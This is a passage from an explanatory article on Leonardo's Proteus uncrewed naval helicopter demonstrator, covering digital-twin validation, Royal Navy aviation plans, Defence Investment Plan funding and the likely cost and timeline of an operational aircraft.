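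Nobody outside the project can check the claim about money, because Leonardo has not published the cost of a flight or of a month's simulation. The company has already paid for the most expensive part of flying, building the helicopter. Each new flight would still need an airfield, a ground crew and engineers who could otherwise be improving the software. But simulation brings diminishing returns, and Proteus has yet to complete a full hour of flight. That first hour would probably be worth more than the thousandth hour of simulation.

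Schunke makes a smaller claim than Colman, and one that few people in the field would dispute. He told Naval News that a digital twin "reduces the need for physical flight testing" and gives engineers more confidence in what they will achieve when they fly.

### Checking the model against the aircraft

A simulation can only be as accurate as its model of the world, so engineers have to check the model against measurements, a process called validation. NASA and the US Department of Defense define validation in nearly the same way, as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. The intended use matters because a helicopter model can be accurate enough for planning a route but far too rough for landing on a ship.

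Engineers check a digital twin by writing down what it predicts, flying the aircraft and comparing the two. In an invented example, the twin predicts that Proteus will drift half a metre while hovering in a 20-knot crosswind, and the real aircraft drifts two metres. This would be harmless over an airfield but could destroy the aircraft beside a ship's hangar. The engineers can adjust the twin until it predicts the correct drift, but they then have to check it in a different wind, because a model adjusted to fit one measurement will naturally match it.

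The January flights gave Leonardo some data for this. An instrument that takes 100 readings a second would have taken about 90,000 in 15 minutes, all during one short routine in one day's weather and, as far as anyone has reported, without mission equipment. Leonardo presumably has far more data on the engine and rotors from the AW09, which should make the twin more accurate than a model of an entirely new helicopter. But the AW09 data can't show how the new fuselage behaves in a strong wind.

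Landing on a ship is especially hard to model. Wind passing the superstructure and hangar breaks into eddies that spill over the flight deck, where the helicopter has to hover. The eddies change with the wind's speed and direction. The deck also rolls and heaves, and the air that the rotor pushes down strikes it and disturbs the flow further. Wardrope told FlightGlobal that the Navy wants an aircraft that can operate from a frigate in the North Atlantic on a dark night in sea state six (waves of four to six metres).

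Navies set wind and deck-motion limits for each combination of helicopter and ship, traditionally through trials at sea. Simulation can make these trials shorter and safer. Before the F-35B fighter first landed on the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in 2018, test pilots practised in a simulator at Warton in Lancashire that modelled the air flowing around the ship. The Navy still held weeks of flying trials at sea. An uncrewed helicopter needs such trials at least as much, because a pilot can improvise when they meet turbulence that the model left out, whereas Proteus would depend on software that engineers had tuned in that model.

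A simulation also depends on engineers' assumptions about the noise a submarine makes and how the sea carries it. If those assumptions are wrong, software that does well in every simulated search may do badly in the Atlantic. Leonardo could check for this without flying Proteus, by playing recordings from Merlin patrols into the software or by having a Merlin drop buoys during a naval exercise and processing the signals on the ground. Either method would test the software on real sound and would probably cost less than sending Proteus on patrol.

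Leonardo could also test much of the mission software in the air without Proteus. If the software can go into "anything", as Colman says, it can go into an existing helicopter with a pilot aboard to take over when something goes wrong.

Shield AI, Leonardo's new software supplier, regularly flies its Hivemind software on aircraft that other companies had already developed. Hivemind first flew a US Navy BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone, in August 2025 so that the team could validate its control laws (Shield AI, 2026). In December it flew two of them over a range in California. Airbus's helicopter tests with Hivemind for the US Marine Corps had reached their seventh round by October 2026. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) reports that this round tested control of the aircraft from widely separated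 places. Flying is probably easier to justify on established aircraft like these than on a one-off such as Proteus. Still, Shield AI sells simulation tools and evidently doesn't regard them as a substitute for flying.

The operational aircraft may have a different airframe, which also weakens Leonardo's case for simulation. The company's digital twin models Proteus, so the new aircraft would need its own model, with a different weight, rotors and tail, and engineers would have to check that model in flight. Leonardo could still use Proteus to learn how well it builds such models. If the twin accurately predicted how Proteus behaved in difficult conditions, the company would have good reason to trust its next model before the next aircraft flew. If the twin was wrong, Leonardo would learn where and by how much, on an aircraft it regards as a cheap testbed.

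Wardrope seems to accept part of this. He told FlightGlobal in February 2026 that another flight was not essential, but that the next phase might involve putting new technology back into the existing aircraft and retesting it. He also said he would not be surprised if a foreign partner asked to see Proteus fly, and that Leonardo might fly it to assure them that it was "a real thing". The Royal Navy had made much the same request.

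### Measurements that would settle the matter

Leonardo should already have some of the evidence. If its engineers recorded the twin's predictions before 10 January, they can compare them with the aircraft's actual drift, tilt and power use. Publishing the size of the errors would reveal little about how the aircraft finds submarines.

The other comparisons would need new trials:

- **Harder flights.** Leonardo would fly Proteus in strong winds and with a heavy payload, without first adjusting the twin to those conditions, and see whether the errors stayed small.
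- **Deck landings.** An aircraft running the landing software would approach a real ship in a range of winds and seas. Engineers would compare where and how hard it touched down with the simulated landings. It need not be Proteus, but each type of helicopter would need its own trials.
- **A submarine exercise.** The software and a Merlin crew would work from the same sonobuoy signals, with a friendly submarine as the target. The results to compare would be missed detections and false alarms, both between the two and against the software's record in simulation.

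Small errors in all conditions would support Colman's view that more flights of this airframe would add little. If the errors grew with the wind or the waves, Leonardo could trust the simulation only in conditions close to those already flown. Most likely, the simulation will be accurate for planning routes and sharing out tasks, but poor for landing on a small deck in a gale.

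## Whether the Royal Navy will get an operational aircraft from it

Proteus is only a demonstrator, so the Royal Navy would have to order a different helicopter for operational use. As of early November 2026, Internetua knew of no such order.

### The plans behind the project

Under its Maritime Aviation Transformation strategy (MATx), the Navy wants uncrewed aircraft to do most of the surveillance, strike and airborne logistics by 2040, according to Janes. The government has promised Parliament less. *Navy* (Carns, 2025), a minister's written answer, said only that "a mix of crewed and uncrewed systems" would do these jobs. The Navy could keep that promise without buying any large uncrewed helicopters, because it already flies small drones alongside its crewed aircraft.

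In February 2026 a naval official told a London conference that the principle was "uncrewed where possible, crewed where necessary". The official also said the Navy was trying to stop thinking in terms of one helicopter replacing another (Jennings 2026, in *IMH 2026*). It wants to decide what effect it needs, then choose the equipment. This is awkward for Leonardo, since a navy that plans this way won't automatically buy a new helicopter when an old one retires.

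MATx is meant to produce the hybrid air wing, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft share the work. Lieutenant Commander John Darcy, a serving officer, describes two early examples in RUSI's *From Tailored Air Group to Tailorable Maritime Aviation*. In an exercise called Dragon Rider, a crewed Wildcat helicopter relayed data between several uncrewed systems and their operators, which let the operators work at longer range. During Operation Highmast, a drone carried stores between ships, which might otherwise have required a crewed helicopter. But the drone depended on specialists from a naval air squadron and on people aboard the ships. Darcy concludes that human involvement was "redistributed rather than removed", and he expects this to continue, so uncrewed helicopters may not reduce the Navy's staffing.

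The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 endorsed the hybrid air wing. Janes found that the review made most of its plans for new aircraft conditional on funding and gave no firm timelines. The passage quoted in TWZ's *Royal Navy To Arm Its Carriers With Long-Range Missiles* mentions "autonomous collaborative platforms" and single-use drones for the carriers, but not helicopters for frigates.

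Atlantic Bastion, which the government launched in December 2025, is the Navy's plan for guarding the North Atlantic against Russian submarines. It combines frigates and patrol aircraft with uncrewed vessels on and under the water, and software that sorts through the sounds they collect. The Royal Navy has said aircraft like Proteus could "potentially" be at the heart of its anti-submarine operations.

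### What the Defence Investment Plan commits to

Ministers deferred decisions on funding all this to the Defence Investment Plan, published on 30 June 2026. The plan sets out £298 billion of spending over the four years to spring 2030 and a less detailed outline to 2035.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) mentions Proteus in a box in the science and innovation chapter but lists no new funding for it. The box credits the Anti-Submarine Warfare Spearhead with delivering the project and UK Defence Innovation with supporting its funding, so Leonardo and Pollard were probably both right about where the money came from. The plan also includes money for RFA Proteus, which is a ship.

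The table shows what the plan gives to Proteus, to other uncrewed aircraft and to the crewed helicopters that compete with them for money.

| Item | Money, 2026 to 2030 | Number and date |
|---|---|---|
| Proteus | No new sum | One demonstrator, already built |
| Autonomous replacement for the Navy's Wildcats | No sum | No number; among investments for 2030 to 2035 |
| Projects PANTHEON and VANQUISH | Almost £240 million on one page, almost £250 million on another | No number |
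| Project NYX, armed drones to fly with the Army's Apaches | £220 million | Up to 24 by 2030 |
| New Medium Helicopter (crewed) | £680 million | 23, no delivery date |
| Merlin | £1.6 billion | Existing fleet |
| Navy Wildcat | £460 million | Existing fleet |

The Wildcat replacement is the closest thing to a commitment. The Wildcat, the smaller of the Navy's two helicopters, flies from frigates and destroyers. *The Hybrid Navy and the United Kingdom's Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, also interprets the plan to mean that autonomous rotorcraft will eventually replace the Wildcat on these ships.

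The plan gives no budget, number or in-service date for the replacement. The Ministry has left much of its spending after 2030 unallocated so that it can buy technology that doesn't exist yet. The Ministry also warns in its notes that the investments are not binding commitments and that it may defer, change or cancel them. Greet (2026), in *Leonardo's Future Plans and Prospects for Merlin and Wildcat*, therefore seems right to treat the replacement as a long-term ambition and to expect the Navy's Wildcats to serve well into the next decade.

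PANTHEON and VANQUISH are funded, but it is hard to tell how much of the money could reach a helicopter. VANQUISH is a trial of a jet-powered drone that can take off from a carrier without a catapult and work alongside the F-35B fighter. Shephard's *Royal Navy launches Project Vanquish to test carrier-launched drone* put the estimated value of the demonstration at £12 million. Naval News' *Royal Navy progresses towards Project Vanquish demo from aircraft carrier* (2026) reports that Commodore Steve Bolton, a deputy director of the Navy's future aviation programmes, described PANTHEON in May 2026 as an umbrella for buying several kinds of uncrewed aircraft for surveillance, strike and carrying loads. The aircraft would share control systems and communications, so that each type doesn't need its own ground station.

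Bolton included aircraft that take off vertically, so PANTHEON could pay for a successor to Proteus. If VANQUISH stays near its estimated cost, most of PANTHEON's £240 million will be available for other things. But over four years that averages £60 million a year for all the aircraft in the programme combined, and the single Proteus demonstrator cost £60 million.

The Ministry's promise for the Army's Project NYX is firmer, with a sum, a maximum number of aircraft and a date. In the same plan, the Ministry also promises weapons for "our new autonomous helicopters" supporting the Apaches, which presumably means NYX. If so, the Army's are the only uncrewed helicopters with a sum, a maximum number and a date.

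Atlantic Bastion gets an additional £1.5 billion over the four years. The Ministry gives the same figure for its wider Hybrid Navy programme, so the two amounts probably overlap. The Ministry's description of Atlantic Bastion includes frigates, patrol aircraft and uncrewed vessels, but not uncrewed helicopters.

The Ministry must publish its first annual update on the plan by July 2027, at about the time Proteus's current funding runs out. It has also promised to start work on new equipment only when it can show that the equipment is affordable. An operational aircraft based on Proteus has no budget line, so it has not yet met that condition.

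### The aircraft the Navy would need

Leonardo and naval sources told Naval News that the operational aircraft would probably have two engines and weigh five to eight tonnes, but have only a modestly larger footprint than Proteus. Wardrope gave FlightGlobal the Wildcat as an example of the likely size. The Wildcat weighs six tonnes, twice as much as Proteus.

Some of the extra weight would allow more range and payload. In the invented example used earlier, Proteus could carry a one-tonne load for three and a half hours. A six-tonne helicopter with double the empty weight and double the fuel burn could carry the same load plus 2,400 kg of fuel, enough for six hours. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because a second engine and an undercarriage strong enough for a heaving deck add weight. The second engine is still worth having, because a single-engined helicopter that loses power over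 the Atlantic comes down in the sea.

A large drone is harder to fit on a frigate, which usually carries only one or two helicopters. Darcy notes that hangar and deck space will remain limited however flexible the air wing becomes. A small drone might fit beside a Wildcat, but one the size of a Wildcat would probably take its place. Roberts told Naval News that the Navy has a clear need to "increase mass", meaning have more aircraft, but a drone large enough to cope with the weather may do little to increase the number on frigates.

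Darcy also warns that an aircraft that works well ashore may not be useful at sea. It needs clearance to fly from each type of ship, and people aboard who can maintain it in the cold, at night and on a moving deck.

The dates are vague. Pollard promised to develop an operational aircraft "during the next decade", which could mean the 2030s or the ten years to 2036, but he did not promise to deliver one in that time. Wardrope told FlightGlobal that Leonardo could deliver a "minimum viable product", a software term for the simplest version that customers can use, in the first half of the 2030s. Full capability would follow in the 2040s, when many of the Navy's crewed aircraft are due to retire. MATx is supposed to reach its goal by 2040.

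The Ministry would have to decide quickly to meet Leonardo's earlier date. Proteus took about three and a half years from contract to first flight, and that work did not involve a second engine, deck trials or approval for service. If the Ministry waited until mid-2030 to order the operational aircraft and Leonardo worked at the same pace, the aircraft would first fly at the end of 2033, leaving about a year for everything else. To have even a basic version in service by the end of 2034, the Ministry would almost certainly have to commit money before 2030.

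### Sixteen missions and the crews who remain

Leonardo has studied more than 16 missions for an aircraft like Proteus, including hunting submarines, attacking ships, watching wide areas of sea, carrying loads and airborne early warning (using radar from a height to spot approaching aircraft and missiles). The investment plan lists an autonomous early-warning system for the carriers among its projects for 2030 to 2035, so Leonardo might be able to offer such an aircraft for a second role. Leonardo has not published the results of its studies, and modelling a mission can show that a design is promising without showing that it is better than the alternatives.

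Even Leonardo expects crewed helicopters to stay. "But the crewed platform remains core, even in MATX," Roberts told Naval News. The company has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells crewed helicopters, but there are good reasons to agree with him. A frigate that replaced its only Wildcat with an uncrewed aircraft would need another way to lift a casualty, deliver a boarding party or rescue someone from the water.

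The Wildcat also carries Martlet and Sea Venom missiles. An uncrewed replacement would need weapons and a settled rule about who authorises their use, or the Navy would have to give the attack role to something else.

### What a fleet might cost

In January 2025 the publisher Shephard forecast a purchase of 37 aircraft for $731 million (roughly £540 million at the exchange rate FlightGlobal used a year later), or about $20 million (£15 million) each. This is an estimate of a possible market, and the Navy has announced no such plan.

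The forecast came a year before Wardrope spoke publicly of an aircraft the size of a Wildcat. If the forecast was based on a three-tonne helicopter and the price rose in proportion to weight, a six-tonne version would cost about $40 million. The 37 aircraft would cost nearly $1.5 billion, and the original budget would buy only 18. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because software and sensors don't double in price when the airframe doubles in weight. If half the original price stayed fixed, each aircraft would cost about $30 million and the same budget would buy 24.

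If the forecast left out development, that cost would be extra. The company would have to design a new airframe, adapt the flight control software to it and test the aircraft at sea, and the cost of this work would be spread over only 37 aircraft.

### The case for spending more

The work has been cheap so far. The three contracts with known values have averaged about £5 million a year since 2013, and the Ministry plans to spend more than six times their total value on the Navy's Wildcats in the next four years alone. The strongest argument for Proteus is that another few years of research would cost much less than choosing the wrong successor. That argument depends on the next phase resolving the questions about ships, weather and real submarines that the simulations can't.

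The Navy's argument about numbers rests partly on wargames. Naval News' *First Sea Lord insists no alternative to Hybrid Navy* quotes the head of the Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, as saying that a hybrid fleet had far more combat mass than the present one and three times its missile capacity. He was talking about the whole fleet, and most of the extra missiles would presumably be on ships. Wargames also rely on assumptions about how well equipment performs, so they can suggest that a working uncrewed helicopter would be useful, but not that Leonardo can build one.

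Exports could make an operational aircraft more affordable. The Aviationist's *Leonardo Proteus Development Contract Extended* (2026) reports that Leonardo would market operational models to foreign users of the Merlin and Wildcat, who already know the company and fly similar missions. Wardrope said that NATO allies had shown interest and that more partners would mean faster development. No ally has publicly contributed money. They may be waiting for the Royal Navy to order first, but the Ministry would find an order easier to justify if partners shared the cost.

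Yeovil needs Proteus less urgently than it did. According to the investment plan, the New Medium Helicopter order will support 3,300 jobs there, against the 100 attributed to Proteus. But that helicopter is an existing design, so it gives engineers less practice at designing a new one. Colman said at Farnborough that the town's future was "not defined by one aircraft type", and he wants it to become a national centre for autonomous systems. If ministers share that aim, they have a reason to fund the software even if they never buy the uncrewed helicopter.

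### The case against

The Ministry has been paying for research on uncrewed helicopters for 13 years and has not committed to buying one for this role. Each phase has produced a case for the next. Some of this is normal, since research is supposed to come before a purchase, and the technology has improved a great deal since 2013. But £5 million a year is small enough that the Ministry could keep spending it for a long time without deciding whether to buy.

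Naval plans are also easy to cancel. *UK DIP 2026* (Scott, 2026) reports that the investment plan cancelled the planned Type 32 frigate, the Type 83 destroyer and a new class of amphibious ship. The Navy had already shelved Vixen, an earlier project for a high-performance carrier drone. An uncrewed Wildcat replacement with no budget would be easier to drop than any of those three types of ship.

Peter Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, has criticised the plan's drones. In *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*, he finds the range of drones impressive at first sight but objects that there is no total procurement figure and that the numbers for some advanced types are small. He was not writing about Proteus, but his criticism applies more strongly to the Navy's helicopter, for which the Ministry has given no number.

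The Navy could also fill the roles with other drones. Naval News' *Aircraft Carriers underpin Royal Navy plans to use UAS* describes Peregrine, a small uncrewed helicopter that can give a frigate round-the-clock surveillance alongside its Wildcat. The Navy is looking separately for a heavy-lift drone to carry supplies. If these take over surveillance and deliveries, the main reason to buy the operational aircraft will be to hunt submarines, its hardest mission.

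Uncrewed vessels may do part of that too. A vessel can listen in one area for much longer than a helicopter can stay in the air, and the investment plan already funds several kinds. A helicopter's advantage is speed. If a vessel detects something 100 km from the nearest frigate, a helicopter flying at 200 km/h can be there in half an hour, while a ship at 50 km/h needs two hours. The Navy will probably want something that can respond that quickly. It already has the Merlin, so its need for an uncrewed helicopter depends on whether it will have too few Merlins or need them for other work.

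The most direct competitor may come from Leonardo itself. The Army will start retiring its Wildcats in 2027, and Greet reports that the company thinks they have plenty of service life left and could be candidates for conversion into uncrewed helicopters. They have two engines and weigh about six tonnes, and the naval version already flies from frigates. Converted Army Wildcats would need naval equipment and would keep the weight and cost of a helicopter designed around a crew, which Leonardo built Proteus to avoid. But the company would avoid most of the work of developing a new airframe.

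The Navy will probably have more uncrewed helicopters by 2040 than it has now. It is less likely to have a new six-tonne submarine hunter from Yeovil by 2035, because the Ministry would have to order it before 2030 and has set aside no identifiable money for it. A converted Wildcat, or a simpler aircraft that drops sonobuoys and leaves the analysis to a Merlin's crew, looks more realistic by then.
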